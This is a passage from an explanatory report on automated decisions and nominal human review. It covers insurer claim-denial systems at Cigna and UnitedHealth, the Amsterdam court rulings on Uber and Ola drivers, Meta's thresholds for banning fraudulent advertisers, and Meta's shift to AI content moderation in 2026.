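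Only the Dutch courts have answered that question for a particular set of decisions. The American rulings have mostly settled which claims may continue, and when judges decide that, they assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for certain tests and treatments that patients have already had. Each bill carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna.

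In March 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with former employees, that medical directors at the insurer Cigna signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A single medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months.

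Cigna had a financial reason to make denials this fast. Ordinarily, a nurse and a medical director reviewed a claim before Cigna denied it, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small bills without review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected the change to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial, which is probably less than an ordinary review would have cost.

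Before PxDx, Cigna paid all claims for the nerve test without examining them, so these patients had no careful review to lose. The need for a doctor's review had still protected them, because it made small denials too expensive to be worthwhile. That protection ended once a doctor could sign 50 denials at a time. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently considered van Terheyden's records, so a slower review inside Cigna might not have helped him as long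 as the doctors applied the same rule.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. According to the company, it covers about 50 low-cost procedures, and Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims, and a physician can appeal or resubmit the claim with a corrected code. The check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for denied charges. Cigna also says that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. It says the software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. The company compares PxDx to the checks that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, makes on the bills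 it receives.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna's lawyers call the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. They say that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They say directors can work efficiently because the policies already summarize the medical evidence. The lawyers add that denial letters give the reasons and explain how to appeal, and that directors reverse denials when someone shows that the test was necessary. Becker's reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that, according to Cigna, a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

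Automatic payment benefits doctors and patients, and some mismatches must be coding mistakes. But the 94% figure can't show whether Cigna was right to deny the other 6%. The comparison with Medicare is also weaker than it looks, because ProPublica found that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject any on medical grounds.

In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna (2024) also cited an article in which Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create PxDx, explained that the system cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. In the same article, Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx claims. He defended this by arguing that manual review would require many more medical directors and make medicine more expensive.

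### What the California court has decided

The fourth version of the complaint against Cigna names six patients. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on it in March 2025, and its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) contains one finding based on evidence, which favours Cigna. A Cigna medical officer testified in writing that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that three of the six patients had no such letter. The patients offered no evidence against this, so Judge Dale Drozd found that PxDx had not handled those three patients' claims.

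Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their plans that covered their treatment. The patients chose not to amend the complaint. The remaining claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, and the patients could win them without proving that any test was medically necessary.

The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because the patients themselves said that doctors used the system. Drozd rejected the idea that software could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" because he thought it contradicted the plain language of the plans. California law also reserves these decisions for licensed health professionals, and Drozd wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the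 algorithm.

Drozd interpreted the promise but did not decide what Cigna's doctors did. Cigna can still win if it proves that they considered each claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

By August 2026 two patients remained as plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent 3 million Cigna members. Under the timetable the two sides proposed, Cigna's reply is due in January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

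### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of care

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. After a serious illness or injury, a patient may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, built a program, nH Predict, that estimates how long a patient will need to stay. It calculates the number of days by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

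Suppose the program predicts 17 days for a woman with a broken hip. That may be a good estimate for patients like her but too short for her, perhaps because she caught an infection in the second week. Someone who knows about the infection has to be free to depart from the prediction.

Two families filed the lawsuit in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and cut off payment too early. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for 19 days of therapy. He and his family spent about $150,000 on a nursing home over the following year, until he died.

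An investigation by the health news site STAT provides the evidence of pressure on staff. *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials*, STAT's report on the lawsuit as reposted by Taranga News, describes internal documents in which managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of their predicted length. The families allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who missed such targets, according to WSFL-TV's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*.

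For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across patients, an employee could let one patient stay longer only if others left early. Either way, staff would have been formally allowed to disagree but had a strong reason not to, much like the Polish client advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. No court has yet decided how UnitedHealth enforced the target or whether it changed anyone's coverage.

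UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide that helps care providers and families plan the support a patient will need in the nursing home and after returning home. It says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. It also asked the court to dismiss the case because the patients had not completed the appeals process. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) has a section on how its care coordinators use nH Predict, so the two sides disagree about what the predictions were for rather than whether staff saw them. A 1% target is harder to explain if the predictions were used only to plan discharges.

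In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed all of the families' claims except those for breach of contract and bad faith, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). As in the Cigna case, the surviving claims rest on a written promise, here that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused in September 2025, as Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports.

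In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce all or some of the documents the families had requested in six of seven categories. The documents cover how the company built nH Predict, whether it intended the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over a late change to UnitedHealth's defence. By October 2026 the court had not approved a class of patients or found that nH Predict caused any denial. Humana, another insurer that used the tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

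### What a 90% overturn rate can prove

The families' complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only 0.2% of patients appeal. News reports often repeat the first figure as nH Predict's "90% error rate", but it is an overturn rate for appealed denials.

Suppose UnitedHealth denied 100,000 claims. Patients would appeal 200 of those denials and win 180. If every appeal were decided correctly, 180 denials would be wrong and 20 right, but nobody would have checked the other 99,800. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

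People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the 90% too high as an estimate for all denials. But many of these patients are old and very ill, and some with excellent cases will be too weak to appeal. The families also accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that no patient completes the process and becomes free to sue. If so, some reversals reflect a legal tactic and are poor evidence that the original denial was wrong.

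A June 2026 federal review gives a better idea of how many denials are wrong, because far more of the patients appealed. The inspector general of the US health department examined June 2024 requests to 19 companies for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The companies cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. According to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for nursing-home care, they denied 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals.

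That makes 171 reversals per 1,000 denials, so if the reversals were correct, at least 17% of the denials were wrong. For requests that naviHealth handled, the overturn rate was 97%. But these were requests to enter a nursing facility, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying for a stay that had already begun. The figures also don't separate denials that followed a prediction from those that didn't. The AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that "some enrollees" had at first gone without necessary care. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) describes insurers' objections to the report.

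### The Amsterdam rulings on drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought against Uber and Ola by drivers, most of them British. In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. The drivers received a notice accusing them of fraud and lost their income from the app. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there was no personal contact with them.

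Uber argued that employees in a specialist risk team had examined the signs of fraud and made each decision. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part in these dismissals was much more than symbolic. Nobody had discussed the suspicions with the drivers before closing their accounts, and Uber had not told the court enough about who the reviewers were and how they had reached their conclusions. The dismissals therefore counted as automated decisions under European data protection law, which entitled the drivers to an explanation. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* treats the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement requires.

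Uber had also argued that it could withhold details of its fraud checks to protect its security and trade secrets, but the court rejected this. Uber still maintained that people had made the decisions, and stressed that the ruling concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

Ola's case was mainly about pay and personal data. In 2021, a lower court found that Ola had made an automated decision to deduct money from drivers' earnings. The drivers' lawyer said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decision-making in this legal sense (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). On appeal, Ola had to disclose the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used to allocate work (Privacy International, *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*).

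Uber didn't give its drivers the explanation of their dismissals that the court had ordered. In October 2023 a court set the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) by Eurofound, an EU research agency. The penalty was for the missing explanation, and the court did not find that the drivers were innocent of fraud. Eurofound lists no later step in the case.

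### Which evidence separates real review from nominal review

Time per case is the easiest evidence to understand. It can show that a review was too short, since a doctor can't weigh a patient's needs in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor who spends five minutes may still be copying the software's answer. Experiments on reviewers also found that extra time doesn't always help. Whether the reviewer could get information that the software didn't have is more revealing. Cigna's own list of what its medical directors look at consists of codes, a policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, most of which the software had already compared. Uber's risk team could have learned something new by asking a driver what had happened.

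For UnitedHealth, the most useful evidence would be how often staff departed from the prediction and how their managers responded. A low rate of disagreement could mean that the tool is accurate, as with the Spanish police and Viogén. Records of employees being disciplined for keeping sick patients in care would be much harder to explain by the tool's accuracy.

The result can also depend on which side must produce the evidence. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show that its human review was real. Three patients in California lost their claims about PxDx because they could not show that the system had handled their bills, although Cigna held the records that might have settled this. The company's account may have been accurate, but a patient who receives a one-page denial cannot tell whether a doctor, a program or both made the decision, and will usually need a lawsuit to find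 out.

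## What Meta's internal documents show about checks on advertisers

Much of what outsiders know about Meta's checks on advertisers comes from leaked internal documents. They span four years and were written by Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety staff. Reuters published a series of stories based on them in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories.

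A leaked document is good evidence of what its writer knew or proposed, but weaker evidence of what the company then did, because managers may have later rejected the proposal or corrected the figures. Outsiders also can't tell which documents are missing. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the documents give a selective and distorted view of how the company deals with scams. But he explained several of the figures in them, which suggests the documents are genuine. US senators Blumenthal and Hawley (2025) asked regulators to investigate, and to take enforcement action "if the reporting is accurate".

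### From submission to a possible ban

Suppose a company submits an advert for an investment scheme, and Meta's software estimates a 90% probability that the company is committing fraud. The advert then goes through these steps.

1. Software checks the advert's text, images and targeting, and may check the page it links to. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, this usually takes less than 24 hours and relies mainly on automated tools, with staff reviewing some adverts.
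2. Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimated probability of fraud is at least 95%. This company scores 90%, so it can go on advertising, but at a higher price.
3. Each time someone opens Facebook or Instagram, software holds an auction for the space in their feed. It combines each advertiser's bid with the advert's quality and the chance that the person will engage with it, as The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* explains. The advert with the best total score wins.
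4. Once the advert is running, Meta may check it again, and users can report it. Meta can then reject the advert or restrict the account, and the advertiser can ask for another review.

The hypothetical marketplace at the start sent its doubtful cases to a human reviewer. According to the leaked documents, Meta responds to doubtful advertisers by charging them more. The company also has a team that vets some of them.

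A scam advert that gets past Meta's checks may also reach the people most likely to fall for it. Meta chooses adverts to match each user's interests, so someone who clicks on one scam advert is likely to see more.

### What a 95% threshold implies

Let p be the probability that an advertiser is fraudulent, K the cost of keeping a fraudulent advertiser, and B the cost of banning an honest one. Keeping the advertiser then costs p × K on average, and a ban costs (1 − p) × B. A company that wants the lowest expected cost should set its threshold where the two are equal. At 95%, that means

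0.95 × K = 0.05 × B, so B = 19 × K

If Meta chose its threshold this way, it treats banning an honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. An 80% threshold would imply a ratio of 4, and a 99% threshold would imply a ratio of 99.

For example, among 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90%, about 900 should be fraudulent and 100 honest. If keeping a fraudster counts as one unit of harm and banning an honest advertiser counts as 19, keeping all 1,000 does 900 units of harm and banning them all does 1,900. Meta would therefore keep them all.

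The ratio depends on the software's estimates being accurate. If only 80% of the advertisers that score 95% are fraudulent, the implied ratio is 4. Meta may also have chosen 95% for another reason, such as limiting complaints from customers.

A high threshold for banning advertisers can be reasonable, because a small business that is wrongly banned may lose most of its customers. But the best threshold depends on whose losses the company counts. If a wrongful ban does $1,900 of harm and each fraudster that stays costs Meta $100, the best threshold for Meta is 95% certainty of fraud. If each fraudster also takes $1,800 from its victims, the best threshold for everyone together is 50%.

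The National Consumers League (2026) and other consumer groups have urged Meta to stop waiting until it is nearly certain of fraud before banning advertisers. A lower threshold for automatic bans would also ban more honest businesses, unless people reviewed the doubtful cases first. Reuters quotes no reply from Meta about the threshold itself.

The documents also show that Meta blocked small advertisers only after flagging them at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, and that some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. If each flag had only a 50% chance of being right and the software's mistakes were independent, the chance that all eight flags were wrong would be 1 in 256. The mistakes may not be independent, since software that misidentifies a company's logo could do so eight times, but a person could probably tell by looking at two or three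 of the adverts. Big spenders run more adverts and so collect more mistaken strikes, which may justify some extra leeway. Meta could allow for that by counting strikes per advert.

### Higher prices for suspected scammers

In 2024 Meta introduced what it calls "penalty bids", which reduce the value of bids from advertisers that look suspicious but score below the threshold for a ban. Suppose an honest shop bids $10 for a thousand views, a suspected scammer bids $12, and their adverts are otherwise equal. If the penalty is a quarter, the suspect's $12 counts as $9, and the honest shop wins. The suspect now has to bid more than $13.33 to win, and if it does, Meta still shows its advert and earns more from it.

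Meta predicted in internal documents that the penalty would lead it to sell fewer scam adverts but earn more from each, which would make up for part of the lost revenue. Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests after the launch, scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly. If those results are right, the penalty did some good and was not simply a way to make money from fraud.

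The penalty also does less harm than a ban to an honest business that the software wrongly suspects. However, it drives out the least profitable scams first, because a fraudster who takes $20,000 from each victim can afford a much higher bid than one who sells fake handbags.

Meta also charged higher prices when there was little doubt that an advertiser was breaking its rules. In 2024 it found that more than half the adverts from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze but did not say when.

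### A limit on lost revenue

Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" in a reply quoted in WSOC-TV's *Meta accused of profiting from fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram*, and said a later review had found that many of the adverts broke no rule. That is plausible for a first estimate, but Meta declined to give a corrected one. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports only that the company put the share below 10%. Another internal document put annual revenue from adverts with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion.

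A document from February 2025 barred the team that vets suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million, in the first half of the year. This limit included revenue from honest adverts that the team blocked by mistake. By comparison, Meta earned about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that it thought carried the highest legal risk.

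Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager in charge had written that the team had "specific revenue guardrails", which sounds more like an instruction than a forecast. But there is weak evidence for Stone's version: earlier in 2025, Meta removed four scam campaigns that together had brought in $67 million a month. Two months without that revenue would have used up almost the whole $135 million, so Meta may have counted such losses differently or been willing to exceed the limit.

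If the limit was firm, it took authority away from reviewers. A reviewer could be sure that an advertiser was a fraud and still be unable to act, because colleagues had already reached the limit. It would also have restricted reviewers most where scams made the most money.

The cost model would predict such a limit, since the victims bear most of the losses. In one document, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and according to another, the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denies that this is company policy. The documents also include plans to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, so Meta intended to give up some of that revenue.

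Agranovich, speaking for Meta, told The Record that scams are bad for business because they undermine trust in its advertising. This harm to the business is probably real, but it builds up slowly, and a limit on lost revenue includes only what the company gives up now.

### Laid-off staff and ignored reports

A planning document for the first half of 2023 records that Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about brand rights. Brands therefore lost at least one way to escalate complaints about, for example, a fraudster posing as a well-known shoe company. The layoffs are surprising because a year earlier Meta had told its safety staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated brands and celebrities.

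Meta was also spending heavily on virtual reality and AI at the time, and it ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers and just "keep the lights on". Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said that Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam adverts. The document is evidence of the layoffs, but it doesn't show what happened to brands' complaints afterwards or how much harm the layoffs did.

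In another document, staff estimated that by 2023 Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, and its goal was to reduce that share to no more than 75%.

Platformer says the 96% refers to reports about adverts, but the document was about messages. The figure also doesn't separate reports that nobody examined from those that Meta examined and got wrong. More reviewers would help with the first kind, but the second might need better rules or training.

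A hacker took over a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter's Facebook account in October 2024 and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. By her estimate, she and her friends reported the account more than 100 times. After about a month it was still active, and a former colleague who thought he was talking to her had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment on the case.

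Better handling of reports would not have stopped the scams that Meta's rules allowed. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples, its staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and false job offers, which staff said broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A careful reviewer following those policies would have left about 112 of the 146 online. Adding reviewers does little if they have to apply a bad rule, as with Robodebt's averaging.

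Reuters quotes no specific reply from Meta to the 96% figure. Stone said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months. That could mean people saw fewer scams, or that they had stopped reporting them because their reports had no effect.

In December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reported that millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views in the EU. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), the Commission also found that users lacked adequate tools to report them, and that the risk had stayed much the same across Meta's first four annual risk reports. These preliminary findings are official evidence that the problem continued after the leaked documents were written.

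Meta rejects the findings. Stone replied that the company removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Neither figure covers the scams Meta missed. Removal counts also don't allow a fair comparison between companies. Platformer suggests that Meta does worse than Google, which removed 415 million scam adverts in 2024, but Google may have received more of them.

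### The team that halved banned adverts from China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can use them to advertise to people elsewhere. Meta's revenue from these companies grew from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. According to internal documents, about 19% of this revenue came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, and about a quarter of all such adverts worldwide came from China.

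In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with these adverts. The table shows how their share of Meta's revenue from China changed. The last column applies each share to the 2024 total, so its amounts are only rough estimates.

| Period | Share from banned adverts | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the team's crackdown | 19% | $3.5 billion |
| End of 2024, after the crackdown | 9% | $1.7 billion |
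| Mid-2025, after Meta disbanded the team | about 16% | $2.9 billion |

According to a late 2024 document, Meta asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", referring to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta then disbanded the team. It also lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese advertising agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had done.

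Stone replied that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone also said the teams doubled their target for reducing scams (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*).

A document from February 2025 fits this account poorly. In it, managers dropped the goal of making Chinese adverts as clean as those from the rest of the world, and planned only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said Meta made that decision to concentrate on the most dangerous scams worldwide. Meta would have needed a very good use for the team's staff elsewhere to justify moving them, because the team had just halved the share of banned adverts from the country that produced the most.

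### Why did the share rise again?

The share fell while the team was working and rose most of the way back after it was gone, as one would expect if the team had caused the fall. Instagram's self-harm figures followed a similar pattern in 2020 when reviewers left and came back. But Meta changed several things at once, so the rebound may have other causes.

One possible explanation for the rebound is the agencies that Meta approved after lifting the freeze. They brought in $240 million a year in advertising, half of which broke the rules. The rise from 9% to 16% is worth about $1.3 billion a year, so unless these agencies grew very quickly, their $120 million a year in banned adverts explains less than a tenth of it. Stone also said that Meta brought the freeze back in late 2024 because of the agencies' misconduct.

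The share of banned adverts could also have risen because honest advertisers spent less. The retailers Shein and Temu, which aren't considered a source of the fraud in the documents, together spent about $17 million a day in 2024, a third of Meta's revenue from China. If nothing else had changed, the share would have risen from 9% to about 11% if they had halved their spending, and to only about 14% if they had stopped advertising.

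Stone blames criminals for a surge in scams across the internet, which could also have raised the Chinese share. But Stone also says that user reports of scam adverts on Meta's platforms fell by more than half over about the same period. If scams there did fall, a worldwide surge is a poor explanation for a rise in banned adverts from China.

Scammers may also have needed a few months to recover from the crackdown, so the share might have risen somewhat even if the team had stayed. When staff proposed closing some Chinese accounts in May 2025, they predicted that the advertisers would move to other accounts and the revenue would return.

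Weaker enforcement therefore probably caused much of the rebound, but the documents don't show how much came from losing the team, how many people were on it, or whether they examined individual adverts. The team seems to have done systemic oversight, looking for patterns across many advertisers, so its results are little evidence of the value of having a person check each one. Monthly figures for China and for a similar country without such a team would make its effect much clearer.

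### Flagged adverts that kept running

Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, which it pays a commission of about 10%. When software flags an ordinary advertiser's advert, Meta often stops showing it immediately, but flagged adverts from these agencies keep running until a person has reviewed them, which can take days or never happen. According to one internal document, the delay was long enough for scammers to gain "massive impressions".

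Suppose software flags 100 partner adverts, 80 of which are scams, and each advert gets 10,000 views a day. If the adverts keep running for the three days it takes a reviewer to reach them, people will see the scams 2.4 million times. If Meta pauses all 100 until then, nobody will see the scams, but 20 honest adverts will lose three days. The reviewer makes the same correct decisions in both cases, so most of the harm depends on whether the adverts run while they await review. If nobody ever reviews them, Meta's rule for adverts awaiting review determines whether they run at all.

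Meta calls this system "mistake prevention", and it protects honest advertisers from software errors. But human review can also weaken enforcement. Adding it helps advertisers and harms users unless Meta has enough staff to do the reviews quickly.

In May 2025 Meta staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had produced $28 million in banned adverts in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague said it would not because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing only accounts that human reviewers had found to be running mostly banned adverts, which accounted for $2.8 million of the $28 million. Before doing so, they wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth did not object. Meta told Reuters that the figures were not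 final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

Stone said that over 18 months, automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million adverts from Chinese partners, usually before users saw them. Meta also reduces the commission of agencies that bring in too many banned adverts, and says it has dropped some agencies. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that a company that measures how often each partner's adverts break the rules can simply drop the worst partners.

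Problems with these agencies continued after the leak. *China-linked AI 'nudify' ads flooded Facebook and Instagram, watchdog says* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, traced about 7,600 adverts for apps that create fake nude images to GatherOne, a Meta partner. Meta replied that it bans such apps and penalises advertisers that break its rules. GatherOne said it follows Meta's policies and was suspending new accounts for such services. Meta has not published its revenue from China for any year since 2024, so outsiders can't work out how much of it still comes from banned adverts.

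## The replacement of content moderators by AI in 2025 and 2026

Facebook's reviewers went home in March 2020, but most were working again within months. In March 2026 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced a lasting change in which AI would take over much of the reviewers' work and Meta would rely less on the outside companies that supply them. Meta's new systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models can take account of context that older classifiers often missed, such as satire or a change in slang.

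### The test a model must pass

Meta (2026) plans to introduce the new systems over several years. It argues that AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, and to areas such as scams and drug sales where offenders keep changing their tactics. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied Meta with moderators.

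Sparing people from viewing graphic content is a good reason to automate moderation, even if the software is no more accurate than they are. Former moderators in Kenya, who worked for Meta through outside firms, have taken the company to court. They earned $1.50 an hour for viewing extremely violent images and described post-traumatic stress and other serious mental health problems, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*.

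According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. The model replaces existing methods only after consistently outperforming them in all of Meta's tests, and staff then continue to track its accuracy.

This rule is demanding, but it compares the model with whatever methods are current. If reviewers' error rate rose from 8% to 12% after Meta cut their number and raised their quotas, a model with a 10% error rate would fail the test before the cuts and pass it afterwards. Meta also requires each model to meet specific accuracy benchmarks, which could prevent this, but it gives no figures for them.

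People will still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make what Meta calls the "most complex, high-impact decisions". Its two examples are reports to law enforcement and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. The original decision to disable an account isn't among them, so a user may have to appeal before a person looks at the case.

Meta published these early results with the plan:

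| Task | Result in early tests |
|---|---|
| Scams that steal login details | Found 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Caught twice as many violations as review teams, with a mistake rate over 60% lower |
| Impersonation of celebrities | User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% |
| Adverts with scams and other serious violations | Views fell by 7% |

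The solicitation result is the most informative because it covers both missed violations and wrongful removals. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. A system that catches twice as many violations correctly removes 1,600 posts. If it also cuts the share of wrongful removals from 20% to 8%, it removes only about 140 posts by mistake. Meta couldn't have achieved this just by changing a confidence threshold, so on this task the software seems much better than the reviewers at telling violations from permitted posts.

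The other results mostly show that the software catches more. Fewer people would report fake celebrity accounts whether Meta removed only the impostors or also removed fan pages and parodies.

### How much work has already moved

Later in 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that Meta wanted the models to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Social Media Today (2026) takes this to mean nearly all decisions about posts and adverts, a broader claim than the other accounts of the report make.

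It isn't clear when Meta had moved half of its moderation work to AI. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, whereas Social Media Today presents 50% as the current share. If The Decoder is right, Meta reached that share before it publicly described its test and promised a careful rollout. Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was only beginning to deploy the more advanced systems.

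Both could be true if the earlier models did a different job. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that Meta was already using language models in spring 2025 to screen out some posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules. Meta said this left reviewers more time for posts that were more likely to be violations. A model used this way saves reviewers' time without removing any posts. Its mistakes are missed violations, which lead to fewer complaints than wrongful removals do.

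People inside Meta told the Financial Times that the company was replacing content moderators with AI mainly to help pay for its huge investments in AI, and that the change would save billions of dollars a year. Meta denies this and says the purpose is better enforcement. It could have both motives, and the savings give it a reason to act before the evidence on enforcement is complete.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

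Meta says that in tests since March, its language models made 13% fewer mistakes on average than people and caught 10% more real violations. This is plausible, since moderators often have only seconds for each post and language models don't get tired. As with solicitation, it would be hard to improve both figures just by moving a threshold.

But the figures don't tell users how likely the software is to treat them correctly. Infobae points out that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know at least the following:

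- Whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals or also missed violations, and whether deleting a business's account counts the same as deleting a comment.
- Whether Meta drew the test posts at random from everything on its platforms or only from posts that someone or something had already flagged.
- How the results differ by language and by type of violation.
- Who decided the correct answer for each post, and whether they knew what the model had chosen.
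- How much time and information the human reviewers had.
- Which model Meta tested. It had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

An average across languages can hide a group that the software treats worse. In this invented example, nine-tenths of the posts are in widely spoken languages, and human moderators make the same number of mistakes in every language.

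| Posts | Mistakes by people, per 1,000 | Mistakes by AI, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In widely spoken languages (90%) | 100 | 80 |
| In other languages (10%) | 100 | 150 |
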